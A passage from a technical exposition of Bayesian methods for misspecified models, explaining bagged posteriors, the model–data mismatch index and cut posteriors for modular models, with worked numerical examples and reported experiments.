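2. computes the ordinary posterior from those M observations, with the usual prior and likelihood;
3. repeats both steps B times and averages the B posteriors.

The average is taken over whole distributions:

bagged posterior(θ) = (1/B) × [posterior(θ | x*₁) + … + posterior(θ | x*_B)],

where x*_b is the b-th resampled data set. If the software represents a posterior by random draws, the analyst only has to pool equal numbers of draws from the B runs. Strictly speaking, the definition averages over all N^M data sets that resampling could produce, and a finite B approximates that average. Huggins and Miller suggest starting with B = 50, estimating the simulation error in the quantities of interest, and increasing B if the error is too large. They found 50 or 100 to be enough in practice. With B = 50,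 the estimated spread of the posterior means has an error of about 10%, which is tolerable for the width of an interval but too much for the probabilities of rare events.

Bagging requires no new algorithm, even for mixture models, but it takes B times as much computation as an ordinary posterior. The B runs are independent, so they can run in parallel. Many posteriors require Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws from a distribution by taking a long series of random steps. In these cases, Huggins and Miller run one long chain on the full data, then start a short chain on each resampled data set from one of the long chain's draws, with the step sizes already tuned.

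The idea comes from phylogenetics, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees, where Waddell, Kishino and Ota suggested it in 2002 and Douady and colleagues used it in 2003. Bühlmann proposed it independently in 2014 and named it BayesBag. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) describes the 2002 paper as mainly about speeding up the search for trees and the 2003 paper as mainly about comparing Bayesian inference with the bootstrap. Bühlmann's version simulated new data sets from a parametric model instead of resampling the observations, which helps little when the model is wrong. In the N(0, 25) example, data sets simulated from the fitted model would have the model's mistaken variance of 1.

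### Jeffrey conditionalization and the two parts of the variance

Huggins and Miller derive the bagged posterior from Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for updating beliefs after learning the probabilities of a variable's values but not which value occurred. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of rain when the barometer falls and a 10% chance when it does not. Someone who learns only that the barometer falls on 30% of days would put the chance of rain at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The rule keeps the model's conditional probabilities of rain but replaces its assumptions about how often the barometer falls with the new frequencies.

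In the derivation, the whole data set takes the place of the barometer and θ takes the place of rain. The model still supplies a posterior for each possible data set, but the true distribution of data sets replaces the one the model predicts:

q(θ) = average of posterior(θ | X) over data sets X drawn from the true distribution.

If the observations are independent, we can estimate the unknown true distribution by the observed frequencies. Drawing N observations from those frequencies is the same as resampling the data with replacement, so q becomes the bagged posterior with M = N.

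A strict Bayesian could object that Jeffrey's rule is for people who have not seen the data set, and the analyst has. If the model is right, conditioning on the observed data is correct. Huggins and Miller, however, want a distribution that also reflects the results the same model would have given on other data from the same source. The derivation shows what the bagged posterior represents, but not that analysts should want such a distribution.

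The variance of the bagged posterior is the sum of two parts:

bagged variance = average posterior variance + variance of the posterior mean,

where both the average and the variance run over resampled data sets. The average posterior variance depends on how much noise the model assumes. The variance of the posterior mean comes from the data, so it is large when the estimate changes a lot from one resampled data set to another.

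In the N(0, 25) example with 100 observations and M = N, every resampled data set gives a posterior variance of 0.01, and the resampled means have a variance of about 25/100 = 0.25. The bagged posterior's variance is the sum, 0.26. Its standard deviation is therefore about 0.51, close to the sample mean's true standard deviation of 0.5. The bagged 95% interval extends 1.0 either side of the sample mean and contains the true mean in about 95% of data sets, compared with 30% for the ordinary interval. In Huggins and Miller's plot of six simulated data sets, all six bagged intervals contained the true mean, while five of the ordinary intervals missed it.

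For smooth models with many observations, Huggins and Miller prove that the bagged posterior is approximately normal with variance

(J⁻¹ + J⁻¹ I J⁻¹)/M.

Bagging therefore adds the sandwich variance to the model's own variance without requiring a separate estimate of I or J. The amount added for each combination of parameters depends on how much its estimate actually varies across datasets. A power posterior multiplies all the variances by roughly the same factor, so it cannot widen the interval for one parameter without widening the others.

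### The overlap criterion

Coverage of the pseudo-true parameter is a useful standard only if the analyst wants to know that parameter. Huggins and Miller also propose a test that applies regardless of which quantity the analyst wants to know. Suppose two teams collect independent data sets from the same source, and each computes an interval by a method with 95% coverage of some quantity. Both intervals contain the quantity with probability at least 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and they overlap whenever both contain it. A method whose intervals overlap less than 90.25% of the time therefore cannot have 95% coverage of any quantity.

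In the N(0, 25) example, the difference between two independent sample means has a standard deviation of 0.71. The ordinary intervals overlap only if the means are within 0.39 of each other, which happens about 42% of the time. The bagged intervals overlap if the means are within 2.0, which happens more than 99% of the time.

The criterion is lenient. For a normally distributed estimate, intervals of the right width overlap 99.4% of the time, so a method could make its intervals 40% too narrow, reducing their true coverage to 76%, and still pass. Huggins and Miller note that a method that always returned the same interval would also pass. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a method, although failing it is strong evidence against one.

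The ordinary posterior can fail badly when there are many dimensions, even if every variance in the model is right. Suppose each observation consists of 49 measurements, which the model takes to be independent with variance 1. The variances are indeed 1, but every pair of measurements has a correlation of 0.5. The sum of the measurements divided by 7 then has variance 25, while the model implies variance 1. Ordinary intervals for the mean of this combination again overlap only 42% of the time, and with more measurements the figure falls toward zero. For Gaussian data and this kind of model, Huggins and Miller prove a lower bound on the overlap of bagged intervals that does not depend on the number of dimensions. With M = N, the bound approaches 95% as N grows.

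### Choosing M for estimation

The variance of the bagged posterior is inversely proportional to M, the size of each resampled data set, so the analyst can adjust the posterior's width by changing M. Huggins and Miller recommend M = N as a cautious default. With this choice, the bagged variance is never smaller than the sandwich variance in large samples. If the model is correct, the model variance and the sandwich variance are equal and the bagged variance is twice what it should be, which makes intervals about 41% too wide.

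To get the width exactly right, write σ² for the model variance of a single observation and s² for the sandwich variance. The bagged variance is (σ² + s²)/M and the correct variance is s²/N. Setting them equal gives

M = (1 + σ²/s²) × N.

If the model is correct, the best M is 2N. In the N(0, 25) example, σ² = 1 and s² = 25, so the best M is 104, close to the default. If the data instead had a standard deviation of 0.5, the ordinary posterior would be too wide and the best M would be 500.

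An analyst can estimate this value by computing the ordinary posterior and the bagged posterior with M = N. If v is the ordinary variance and v* is the bagged variance, the estimate is

M̂ = N × v*/(v* − v),

which in the example is 100 × 0.26/0.25 = 104. When there are several quantities of interest, Huggins and Miller take the smallest M̂, so the intervals for the others may be too wide. A strong prior can also distort the estimate. It holds the posterior means close together across resampled data sets, so v* − v is too small and M̂ is too large. They derive a second formula that corrects for this using the prior variance.

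The same comparison yields a diagnostic, the model–data mismatch index:

mismatch index = 2N/M̂ − 1 = 1 − 2v/v*.

The index is near 0 when the posterior has the right width, approaches 1 when it is much too narrow and approaches −1 when it is much too wide. In the N(0, 25) example it is 0.92. The index is undefined if the bagged variance is smaller than the ordinary one, which can happen when the model fits very badly, the sample is small or the posterior has several peaks.

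In simulations, the index was also high or undefined when the likelihood was correct but the prior made the true coefficients very unlikely, or when strongly correlated predictors left the coefficients poorly determined. A high value is a reason to look for a problem, but it does not show which part of the model is at fault.

### Experiments on estimation and prediction

Huggins and Miller tested the overlap criterion on a linear regression in which the response really depended on the cubes of the predictors. They simulated 100 pairs of data sets and compared the intervals for the regression's value at 100 test points. Bagged intervals met the bound at every test point, while ordinary intervals often or always failed to meet it, depending on the credibility level. The failures became more common when the number of predictors grew with the sample size. When the number of predictors was fixed,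 more data reduced the failures or made no difference.

They also measured predictions by the average log density, in nats, that each posterior gave to new observations. An advantage of one nat means that the density is e (about 2.7) times as high. When the linear model was correct, the ordinary posterior was sometimes better, by at most about 0.2 nats. When the response was cubic, the bagged posterior was better by between 0.2 and nearly 10 nats.

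The crime-rate experiment used real data on 1,994 communities in the United States. A Poisson regression predicted violent crimes per 100,000 people from 100 characteristics of each community, with a prior that pulled most coefficients toward zero. In each of 50 repetitions, Huggins and Miller held out 20% of the communities, split the rest randomly in half, and compared the posteriors from the two halves. They used M = N and B = 50, and B = 25 gave nearly identical results. The bagged intervals met the overlap bound in every repetition, while the ordinary intervals overlapped less often than the bound requires in the vast majority of repetitions at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels.

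Bagging also improved the predictions, raising their average log density from −5.4 to −4.3, and it changed some conclusions. The ordinary posterior for the coefficient of upper-quartile rent lay clearly below zero, but the bagged posterior had a sharp peak at zero with a tail on the negative side. The bagged posteriors for the coefficients of the Asian and Hispanic population shares had several peaks and much more probability near zero. Widening the ordinary posterior would not have produced these shapes.

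A Poisson model sets the variance of a count equal to its mean, but crime figures usually vary more than that. A model with a separate variance parameter might have achieved part of this improvement more easily than bagging, but Huggins and Miller compared only the two posteriors of the Poisson model.

A simulation in the 2019 paper by Huggins and Miller used three-level data, such as 100 communities with eight mothers in each and three births per mother. The model predicted a yes-or-no outcome for each birth and allowed for differences between mothers and between communities. When these differences were independent, as the model assumed, the ordinary posterior predicted better. When they had an unmodelled correlation of 0.99, the bagged posterior predicted better. Both posteriors did better than four methods based on maximum likelihood, including one that bootstrapped the maximum likelihood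 estimate, so the bootstrap alone does not explain the results.

Bagging made little difference to prediction where the index indicated no mismatch. Huggins and Miller analysed four cancer data sets with between 54 and 102 patients and thousands of gene measurements each. The index was below 0.1 in all four, so they used M = 2N. The average differences in log density ranged from −0.008 to 0.018 nats. Several coefficients changed noticeably, however, and some bagged means were more than twice as large as the ordinary ones.

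The same paper reports that bagging often helped even when the likelihood was correct, particularly with a prior that pulled the coefficients too strongly toward zero. The index was undefined for many of these data sets, so Huggins and Miller set M = 2N, which in effect counts each observation twice and halves the weight of the prior. Some of the gain probably came from weakening a bad prior, which the analyst could have done directly.

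### Choosing between models

Bayesian inference can also compare whole models by giving each one a posterior probability. If all the models are wrong and two of them fit about equally well, these probabilities can be almost arbitrary.

Suppose one model says that a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 and another says 0.6, while the true probability is 0.5, so the two models are equally wrong. With equal prior probabilities, the log odds in favour of the second model are 0.405 times the difference H − T, where H and T are the numbers of heads and tails. After 10,000 tosses this difference has a standard deviation of 100, so a typical data set gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to one for one model or the other, and chance determines which model is favoured. More tosses make the problem worse, because the typical size of the log odds grows like √N, where N is the number of tosses. Huggins and Miller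 prove that for two models with equally good fit, the ordinary posterior probability of each tends to 1 in half of all data sets and to 0 in the other half.

Under bagging with M = N, the posterior from each resampled data set puts nearly all its probability on one model. The bagged probability of the second model is therefore roughly the share of resampled data sets with more heads than tails. The difference between heads and tails varies around its observed value across resampled data sets as widely as the observed difference varies around zero, so this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This is better than near certainty, but the bagged probability still depends heavily on chance variation in the observed data.

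A smaller M gives a steadier answer. If the observed difference between heads and tails is S, the resampled differences average (M/N) × S with a standard deviation of √M, so the bagged probability is approximately

Φ(√(M/N) × S/√N),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As M/N falls toward zero, this approaches Φ(0) = ½. Huggins and Miller prove that the limit is ½ for any prior that gives both models positive probability, as long as M grows faster than √N.

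The price is a slower response to real differences. If the true probability of heads is 0.51, the second model is slightly better. For 10,000 tosses the formula gives these results:

| Posterior | Equal fit: data sets in which one model gets over 95% | Heads at 0.51: typical probability of the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | almost 1 |
| Bagged, M = N | 10% | 0.98 |
| Bagged, M = N^0.95 = 6,310 | 4% | 0.94 |
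| Bagged, M = N^0.75 = 1,000 | almost none | 0.74 |

The ordinary posterior's confidence in the better model is typical but not guaranteed. In about 2% of data sets it is just as confident in the worse one. With M = N, the chance that the bagged posterior gives the better model less than 10% is about 5 in 10,000. (Huggins and Miller print 7 in 100,000 for this case, which is what their formula gives for M = N/2.)

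They recommend M = N^0.95 as the default for choosing between models. It satisfies the conditions for the limit of ½ and loses little when one model is correct or clearly better. The limit matters little in practice at this setting, because N^0.95 is still half of N when N is a million. N would have to exceed 10³⁵ for two equally good models to get probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 in 95% of data sets. The support for N^0.95 therefore comes from simulations, in which it made the results noticeably more stable with little loss.

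Huggins and Miller suggest M = N^0.75 when the model is badly wrong and data are plentiful. Their workflow first computes the mismatch index with M = N in a model that would be correct if any candidate were, such as the regression with all the predictors. If the index is below 0.3, or the data are few relative to the number of parameters, the analyst uses M = N^0.95, and otherwise M = N^0.75. Huggins and Miller describe these powers as rough guidelines.

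A small M also requires a large enough B, because some observations might otherwise never enter the analysis. Huggins and Miller show that every observation appears in at least one resampled data set with probability above 1 − δ if

B ≥ (N − ½) × log(N/δ)/M.

With 10,000 observations and δ = 0.01, this requires B = 22 for M = N^0.95 and B = 139 for M = N^0.75.

None of this advice applies to estimation, where a smaller M only makes the posterior wider. An analyst who chooses predictors and then estimates their coefficients may need a different M for each step.

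### Predictors and whales

Huggins and Miller tested model choice on a simulated regression with ten correlated predictors. The response depended on the cube of the fifth predictor, but the model was linear with at most two predictors. Because the model was misspecified, predictors 2 and 3 tied with predictors 7 and 8 for the best fit. In large samples, the ordinary posterior concentrated on one pair or the other, about equally often across 50 data sets. With M = N or N^0.95, the bagged posterior spread its probability over the same four predictors, in proportions that varied between data sets. With M = N^0.75, it was much more stable and gave more probability to predictors 4, 5 and 6, which fit almost as well.

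They also split each of four real data sets into three or five parts and computed the probability that each predictor belongs in the model. With bagging, these probabilities generally varied less between the parts and were closer to those from the full data. The index suggested misspecification in the two sets of house prices (1.00 for California and 0.62 for Boston) and none in a set of diabetes measurements (0.03). It was undefined for the fourth set, which had 105 predictors and only 371 observations.

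Evolutionary trees pose the same problem on a larger scale, since every possible tree counts as a separate model. Biologists have long reported that Bayesian methods give contradictory trees, each with probability near 1, when the genetic data or the model of evolution changes slightly. Huggins and Miller analysed mitochondrial DNA from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus, using four models of how DNA changes and one of how the corresponding amino acids change. The DNA models were JC, which is the simplest, and the more elaborate HKY, GTR and "mixed". For each analysis they found the smallest set of trees that held 99% of the probability, then measured how much probability the sets from two analyses had in common. The bagged figures below are 80% intervals, which allow for the error from using a finite B, here 100.

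| Comparison | Ordinary overlap | Bagged overlap, M = N |
|---|---|---|
| JC and GTR | 0% | 38–51% |
| JC and amino acids | 0% | 3–8% |
| HKY and amino acids | 56% | 32–42% |
| GTR and mixed | 99% | 79–89% |
| JC, two halves of the data | 0% | 21–32% |
| GTR, two halves of the data | 38% | 36–44% |
| Amino acids, two halves of the data | 0% | 0.3–1.5% |

Bagging usually restored some agreement where the ordinary analyses gave completely contradictory results, but it often reduced the overlap where they already agreed, because it spread the probability over more trees. With the amino-acid model, the results from the two halves hardly agreed under either method.

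Huggins and Miller checked whether the bagged posteriors overlapped more only because they were too vague, by comparing them with the ordinary posterior of the mixed model. This model is the most flexible of the DNA models, and its ordinary posterior put 99% of its probability on two trees. The bagged posteriors from all four DNA models included both trees, with between about 21% and 74% of their probability on them. The bagged posteriors were therefore not uselessly vague, but because the true tree is unknown, the experiment measures only how reproducible the results are.

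The whale data also show a weakness in the mismatch index. It was 0.84 for the mixed model and only 0.23 for JC, although JC makes the crudest assumptions. Huggins and Miller suspect that the JC value understates the misfit. The index measures whether the posterior has the right width, and a poor model's posterior can have about the right width and still be wrong about the tree.

### What resampling leaves in place

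Resampling single observations assumes they are independent. Suppose 100 readings come in ten batches of ten, and all the readings in a batch share the same error. The data then contain only ten independent errors. Resampling the readings one by one treats all 100 errors as independent, which makes the estimated variance of the mean ten times too small. An analyst who knows about the batches can resample whole batches instead. For time series, Huggins and Miller suggest resampling blocks of consecutive observations, but their theory covers only independent data.

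A more basic limit is that bagging does not correct the posterior's centre. Huggins and Miller prove that, in large samples, the bagged posterior has the same centre as the ordinary one. The log-likelihood of a resampled data set is approximately quadratic in θ near its peak, which lies at θ̂ + e. Here θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate from the original data, and e depends on which observations the resampling repeated. Resampling is equally likely to draw any observation, so e averages zero. Each resampled posterior is approximately normal around its own θ̂ + e, and averaging them adds the variance of e but leaves the centre at θ̂. As the sample grows, θ̂ approaches the pseudo-true parameter, and so does the bagged posterior.

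With the faulty sensor, almost every resampled data set also contains about 5% bad readings. The bagged posterior is therefore still centred near 1 instead of 0, and with 10,000 readings its 95% interval extends only 0.09 on either side. In the regression with ten predictors, bagging with M = N split the probability between the two best-fitting pairs, neither of which included the predictor that mattered.

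Bias that affects every observation equally is even harder to detect. Suppose an instrument always reads 0.5 too high, so the data follow N(0.5, 1) when the true value is 0. Every resampled data set contains the same offset. With 10,000 readings, the bagged interval is 0.5 plus or minus 0.03. The mismatch index is near zero because the readings vary exactly as much as the model assumes. Two teams using the same instrument would also pass the overlap test, since their intervals would overlap around the wrong value. A coarsened posterior would at least stop narrowing at a width set by α, while the bagged posterior keeps narrowing as the data accumulate. Detecting the offset requires information that resampling cannot provide, such as readings of a reference standard whose true value is known.

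## Cutting a suspect module off from trusted parameters

Suppose an analyst has a few readings from an accurate instrument and many from one that reads too high. A joint model of both instruments can still give a wrong estimate of the measured quantity, because the biased readings also influence it. A cut posterior removes that influence by estimating the shared parameters from the trusted data alone. It then carries those estimates and their uncertainty into the analysis of the other data.

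Models built by different groups of scientists often combine trusted and suspect parts. *Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model of air pollution and health. Its pollution module relies on climate science and monitoring stations, and its health module on medical science and patient records. In a full Bayesian analysis, a mistake about how pollution causes illness can change the estimate of how much pollution there was.

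### The feedback term

Two modules are enough to show how this happens. The upstream module has data Y₁, which depend only on a parameter θ₁. The downstream module has data Y₂, which depend on θ₁ and on a further parameter θ₂. The ordinary posterior for the joint model, called the full posterior, is

p(θ₁, θ₂ | Y₁, Y₂) ∝ p(θ₁) p(Y₁ | θ₁) × p(θ₂ | θ₁) p(Y₂ | θ₁, θ₂).

The first two factors are proportional to p(θ₁ | Y₁), the posterior from the upstream data alone. For any fixed θ₁, Bayes' theorem turns the other two into p(Y₂ | θ₁) p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y₂). The full posterior is therefore proportional to

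p(θ₁ | Y₁) × p(Y₂ | θ₁) × p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y₂).

The middle factor is the feedback term. It is the probability of the downstream data at a given θ₁, averaged over the prior for θ₂:

p(Y₂ | θ₁) = ∫ p(Y₂ | θ₁, θ₂) p(θ₂ | θ₁) dθ₂.

This term is the only route by which Y₂ affects the estimate of θ₁, and it acts like an extra likelihood.

The cut posterior leaves the feedback term out:

cut posterior(θ₁, θ₂) = p(θ₁ | Y₁) × p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y₂).

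To sample from the cut distribution, one draws θ₁ from the upstream posterior, holds that value fixed, and draws θ₂ from its posterior given θ₁ and Y₂. The second draw is often hard to carry out exactly. The manual of OpenBUGS, a program for fitting Bayesian models, compares a cut to a valve that lets prior information flow down but stops likelihood information from flowing up. Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, wrote down the distribution that the cut is meant to produce.

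An older way to avoid feedback is to compute a single estimate of θ₁ from Y₁ and plug it into the downstream module. Jacob and colleagues report that oceanographers usually do this by feeding one representative run of a physical ocean model into a model of marine life. Plugging in an estimate also keeps Y₂ from influencing θ₁, but it ignores the uncertainty about θ₁, so the distribution for θ₂ is too narrow. The cut posterior instead averages the distribution for θ₂ over the plausible values of θ₁.

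### Two instruments

This example adapts one from *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models* (Bayarri, Berger and Liu, 2009). A trusted instrument gives 25 readings of a quantity θ₁, and their mean is 0, which is also the true value. A suspect instrument gives 10,000 readings with mean 1. Each reading has noise of variance 1. The model allows the suspect instrument a bias θ₂, so its readings follow N(θ₁ + θ₂, 1). The prior for θ₁ is flat, and the prior for θ₂ is N(0, 0.1²), which is far too optimistic about the bias.

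In the feedback term, the suspect mean is centred on θ₁ with variance 0.1² + 1/10,000 = 0.0101. A mean of 99 trusted readings would have the same variance, so the suspect data carry as much weight in the full posterior as 99 unbiased readings. The resulting estimate of θ₁ is the weighted average (25 × 0 + 99 × 1)/124 = 0.80. The table gives posterior means, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

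| Method | Quantity θ₁ (truth 0) | Bias θ₂ (truth 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.80 ± 0.09 | 0.20 ± 0.09 |
| Cut posterior | 0.00 ± 0.20 | 0.99 ± 0.20 |
| Plug-in with θ₁ = 0 | fixed at 0 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Full posterior with bias prior N(0, 1) | 0.04 ± 0.20 | 0.96 ± 0.20 |

The 10,000 readings make it almost certain that θ₁ + θ₂ is near 1, but they do not determine how that sum divides between the two parameters. The full posterior splits the sum using the prior, so it assigns most of the bias to the quantity itself. The cut posterior estimates θ₁ from the trusted readings and attributes the remainder to bias. Its standard deviation for θ₁ is 0.20, which is what 25 readings alone would give.

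The plug-in result for the bias looks excellent here only because the trusted mean happened to equal the truth. That mean has a standard deviation of 0.2 across data sets. If the trusted mean had been 0.2, the plug-in method would have given a bias of 0.79 ± 0.01, about 20 standard deviations from the truth, while the cut posterior would have given 0.79 ± 0.20. Over repeated data sets, a 95% plug-in interval for the bias would contain the true value only about 8% of the time.

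In the last row of the table, the prior for the bias has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1. The suspect readings then count as about one trusted reading, and the full posterior nearly matches the cut posterior, so no cut is needed. A better model can therefore replace a cut, and here it would be the more natural choice, since the two means are so far apart that the narrow prior is hard to defend. But the analyst has to know what form the error takes to add it to the model, while a cut requires knowing only which module contains the error.

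Jacob and colleagues simulated a version with 100 trusted and 1,000 suspect readings and the same narrow prior for the bias. They scored each method by the total log density it gave to the trusted readings when predicting them one after another. The upstream module alone scored −144.5 and the full model scored −165.0. Predicting every reading from the prior for θ₁, without updating on any data, scored −151.4. The suspect readings therefore made the full model predict the trusted readings worse than the prior did.

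The order was reversed for predictions of the suspect instrument, where the full model scored −1,423.2 and the cut posterior −1,443.4. These predictions depend only on the sum θ₁ + θ₂. The full model can reach the right sum by adjusting both parameters, while the cut posterior can adjust only the bias, and the narrow prior limits how far. A method can therefore predict Y₂ well and still be badly wrong about θ₁.

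### Papillomavirus and cervical cancer in 13 countries

Plummer's example comes from an epidemiological study of how strongly cervical cancer rates rise with the prevalence of high-risk human papillomavirus (HPV) across 13 countries. About 20 types of HPV are high-risk, meaning that they cause cervical cancer. Plummer used the data for women aged 55 to 64, the age group with the strongest correlation.

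The upstream module uses surveys. In each country, the number of infected women in the sample follows a binomial distribution with an unknown prevalence. The downstream module uses cancer registries. The number of cases follows a Poisson distribution, and its rate per woman-year depends on the prevalence through

log(rate) = intercept + slope × prevalence.

Plummer calls this relationship speculative. It places all 13 countries on one curve, with only Poisson variation around it. If a country has more cases than its surveyed prevalence would predict, the full posterior can shift toward a higher prevalence because that improves the fit. The cancer registry data then influence estimates that should come from the surveys.

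Plummer compared the full posterior for the slope with a cut posterior, computed by drawing 1,000 sets of prevalences from the survey module and fitting the regression separately to each. The two distributions hardly overlapped. In the cut posterior, the slope varied much more between fits than within any one of them. Plummer puts the proportion of missing information at 0.98, which means that roughly 98% of the slope's variance comes from uncertainty about the prevalences. A plug-in estimate would ignore this uncertainty, so its interval would be only about a seventh as wide.

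When Jacob and colleagues reanalysed the data, the full posterior for prevalence matched the survey results in some countries but not in others. The survey module alone predicted the survey counts better than the full model did, with a log score of −64.8 compared with −74.9. As with the two instruments, the full model predicted the downstream data better. Its log score on the cancer counts was about 109 nats higher than the cut posterior's, which was about 340 nats higher than the plug-in estimate's.

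The true slope is unknown, so these results cannot show that the cut posterior is closer to it. They do show that the estimated slope depends heavily on whether the regression can revise the prevalence estimates from the surveys. Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, prefer the cut posterior here because its slope is easier to interpret. The slope summarises how cancer varies with HPV prevalence, so it is useful only if the prevalence estimates are sound. A better regression might again make the cut unnecessary. For example, if each country had its own random deviation from the curve, the model could account for an unusual cancer rate without changing the prevalence estimate.

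### Drug doses and treatment assignment

Plummer notes that researchers have studied cuts most extensively in models of how drugs work. These models have a pharmacokinetic module, which describes how the body processes a drug, and a pharmacodynamic module, which describes the drug's effects. The first might estimate from blood samples how fast each patient clears the drug, and the second might relate the drug's concentration to a change in blood pressure. According to Jacob and colleagues, scientists generally consider the pharmacokinetic module more reliable.

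Suppose the second module assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the concentration, when it actually levels off. Patients with high concentrations then respond less than the module predicts. The full posterior can reduce this discrepancy by lowering the estimates of their concentrations, even if the blood samples contradict the lower estimates. Cutting the feedback from the second module prevents this. Lunn and colleagues (2009) compared four versions of such a model with different cuts, which they interpreted as different degrees of confidence in the pharmacokinetic module relative to the pharmacodynamic one.

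In studies of treatment effects, the order of events can be the reason for a cut. If people were not assigned to treatment at random, researchers often estimate each person's propensity score, the probability of treatment given characteristics such as age. They then compare treated and untreated people with similar scores. A full Bayesian analysis uses the outcomes to help estimate these scores, which seems odd because treatment is assigned before anyone knows the outcome.

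Jacob and colleagues compared the full posterior, the cut posterior and the plug-in estimate on a simulated data set with 1,000 people and six characteristics, using a design by Zigler (2016). The propensity module was correct, but the outcome module, which sorted people into five groups by propensity score, could not represent the true relationship between the characteristics and the outcome. The treatment had no effect, but the full posterior put the effect below zero. The cut posterior and the plug-in estimate were both centred near zero.

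### Choosing the modules and the direction of the cut

The modules are easy to see in these examples, but in a larger model the same parameters and data can belong to several parts, and an analyst needs a rule for separating them. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (Liu and Goudie, 2024) gives such a rule for any model that can be drawn as a directed acyclic graph. In these graphs, an arrow from one quantity to another means that the distribution of the second depends on the first, and no path of arrows returns to its starting point.

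The analyst begins by dividing the observations into groups, for example by study or by instrument. To build the module for one group, the analyst

1. starts from each observation in the group and follows the arrows backwards;
2. adds every quantity along the way to the module;
3. stops at the first observation that belongs to another group, which also joins the module, or continues until there are no more arrows to follow.

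Liu and Goudie prove that a module built this way contains enough data to estimate its parameters without the other module. Modules usually overlap. In the two-instrument example, the trusted module contains Y₁ and θ₁, and the suspect module contains Y₂, θ₁ and θ₂, so they share θ₁.

The arrows then determine which module can be upstream. Module A can be upstream of module B if an arrow leads from something they share to something that only B contains. Sometimes only one order is possible. If both are, Liu and Goudie advise placing the suspect module downstream. If neither is possible, the modules share nothing, and their analyses are separate even under the full posterior.

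Cutting in the wrong direction can be worse than not cutting at all. Either instrument's module can go upstream, because both sets of readings depend on θ₁. If the analyst puts the suspect module upstream, its 10,000 readings determine both parameters, and the estimate of θ₁ becomes 1.00 ± 0.10. The estimated bias is then 0.00 ± 0.10, the same as its prior, and the trusted readings influence neither estimate. In the HPV example, Jacob and colleagues predicted the surveys from the cancer data alone, and the log score fell from −64.8 to −262.7.

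Liu and Goudie's main example is a study of whether an exposure causes a disease. The main study records outcomes for many people but measures their exposure only through an imprecise substitute, such as a questionnaire. A smaller validation study measures both the true exposure and the substitute but records no outcomes. The two studies share the parameters that describe how exposure varies between people and how the substitute depends on true exposure. Liu and Goudie put the validation study upstream because its data were collected more carefully, so it alone determines the shared parameters. The main study then estimates the effect of the exposure given their values. The opposite order would discard the validation study, because every parameter in it also appears in the main study.

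To get three modules, Liu and Goudie start with two and split one by dividing its data again. The three modules may form a chain, or one may feed the other two, or two may both feed the third. In a chain from pollution to personal exposure to illness, the illness data could not change the estimates of exposure or pollution, and the exposure data could not change the estimates of pollution. Further splits extend the method to any number of modules.

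They also describe a cut within a single module, for an analyst who trusts the prior for some parameter more than the data. In the exposure study, for instance, the analyst could estimate each person's true exposure from characteristics such as age and ignore whether the person became ill. The analyst would still use the illness data to estimate other parameters in the module.

There are many ways to combine the upstream posterior for θ₁ with some distribution for θ₂, so the cut posterior needs a justification of its own. One comes from its KL divergence from the full posterior, which is the sum of two parts:

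- the divergence between the two distributions of θ₁;
- the average divergence between their distributions of θ₂ given θ₁.

Once the analyst decides to learn θ₁ from Y₁ alone, the first part is fixed. The second part is zero for the cut posterior, because it takes the distribution of θ₂ given θ₁ from the full posterior. Among distributions that exclude feedback, the cut posterior is therefore the closest to the full posterior. Liu and Goudie prove a result of this kind for their general graphs, extending earlier proofs for the two-module case.

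### Whose beliefs a cut posterior represents

Plummer points out that a cut posterior "cannot represent the coherent belief of any individual". In the example of the two instruments, a person who believed that the bias was probably within 0.1 or 0.2 of zero, and who saw means of 0 and 1, would have to conclude that θ₁ was probably near 0.8. The cut posterior uses that person's prior on the bias to estimate the bias, but not to estimate θ₁.

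The formula shows the same inconsistency. The cut posterior equals the full posterior divided by the feedback term, p(Y₂ | θ₁), and rescaled. Bayes' theorem would give this result if the prior for θ₂ were p(θ₂ | θ₁)/p(Y₂ | θ₁). But that expression depends on Y₂, and a prior is supposed to describe beliefs held before seeing the data.

Plummer suggests that a cut posterior might instead represent the consensus of two people who see different data and communicate through summaries. One analyses the surveys and publishes estimates of HPV prevalence with their uncertainty. The other uses these estimates, without revising them, to study cancer rates. He notes that scientists do communicate this way, but leaves the theory to future work.

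A more formal reply comes from generalised Bayesian updating, which replaces the likelihood with a loss function chosen by the analyst. The ordinary posterior is the distribution q that minimises

average loss under q + KL(q, prior),

where the loss at each parameter value is minus the log-likelihood. Other losses give other updating rules, and these can be useful when the analyst does not believe the likelihood. The cut posterior results from the loss

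−log p(Y₁ | θ₁) − log p(Y₂ | θ₁, θ₂) + log p(Y₂ | θ₁),

where the last term cancels the feedback. Frazier and Nott credit Carmona and Nicholls (2020) and Nicholls and colleagues (2022) with showing that the cut posterior is a generalised posterior of this sort.

Coherence has a different meaning in this theory, which is that an analyst who receives data in batches should reach the same result as one who receives them all at once. Nott and colleagues report that Nicholls and colleagues examined this property for partial versions of the cut posterior, which reduce feedback without removing it. The cut posterior itself has the property if the analyst recomputes the feedback term for each batch from the current distribution of θ₂. If Y₂ arrives in batches a and b, the terms removed are p(a | θ₁) and p(b | θ₁, a), whose product is p(Y₂ | θ₁), the term removed when the data are pooled. Coarsening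 with a fixed α lacks this property.

The reply answers the charge that cutting is arbitrary, but it does not make the cut posterior a single person's belief or justify choosing this loss over the ordinary one. That justification has to come from the analyst's distrust of the downstream module. If the analyst can say what is wrong with the module, modelling the flaw explicitly avoids the objection altogether, as the wider prior did for the two instruments.

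### What a cut guarantees

Frazier and Nott assume that the upstream module is correct at some true value of θ₁, but that no value of θ₂ makes the downstream module correct. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the cut posterior's probability within any fixed distance of the true θ₁ approaches one as the data grow. The full posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true parameter instead. If the pseudo-true value of θ₁ differs from the true one, the full posterior's probability near the true value falls to zero.

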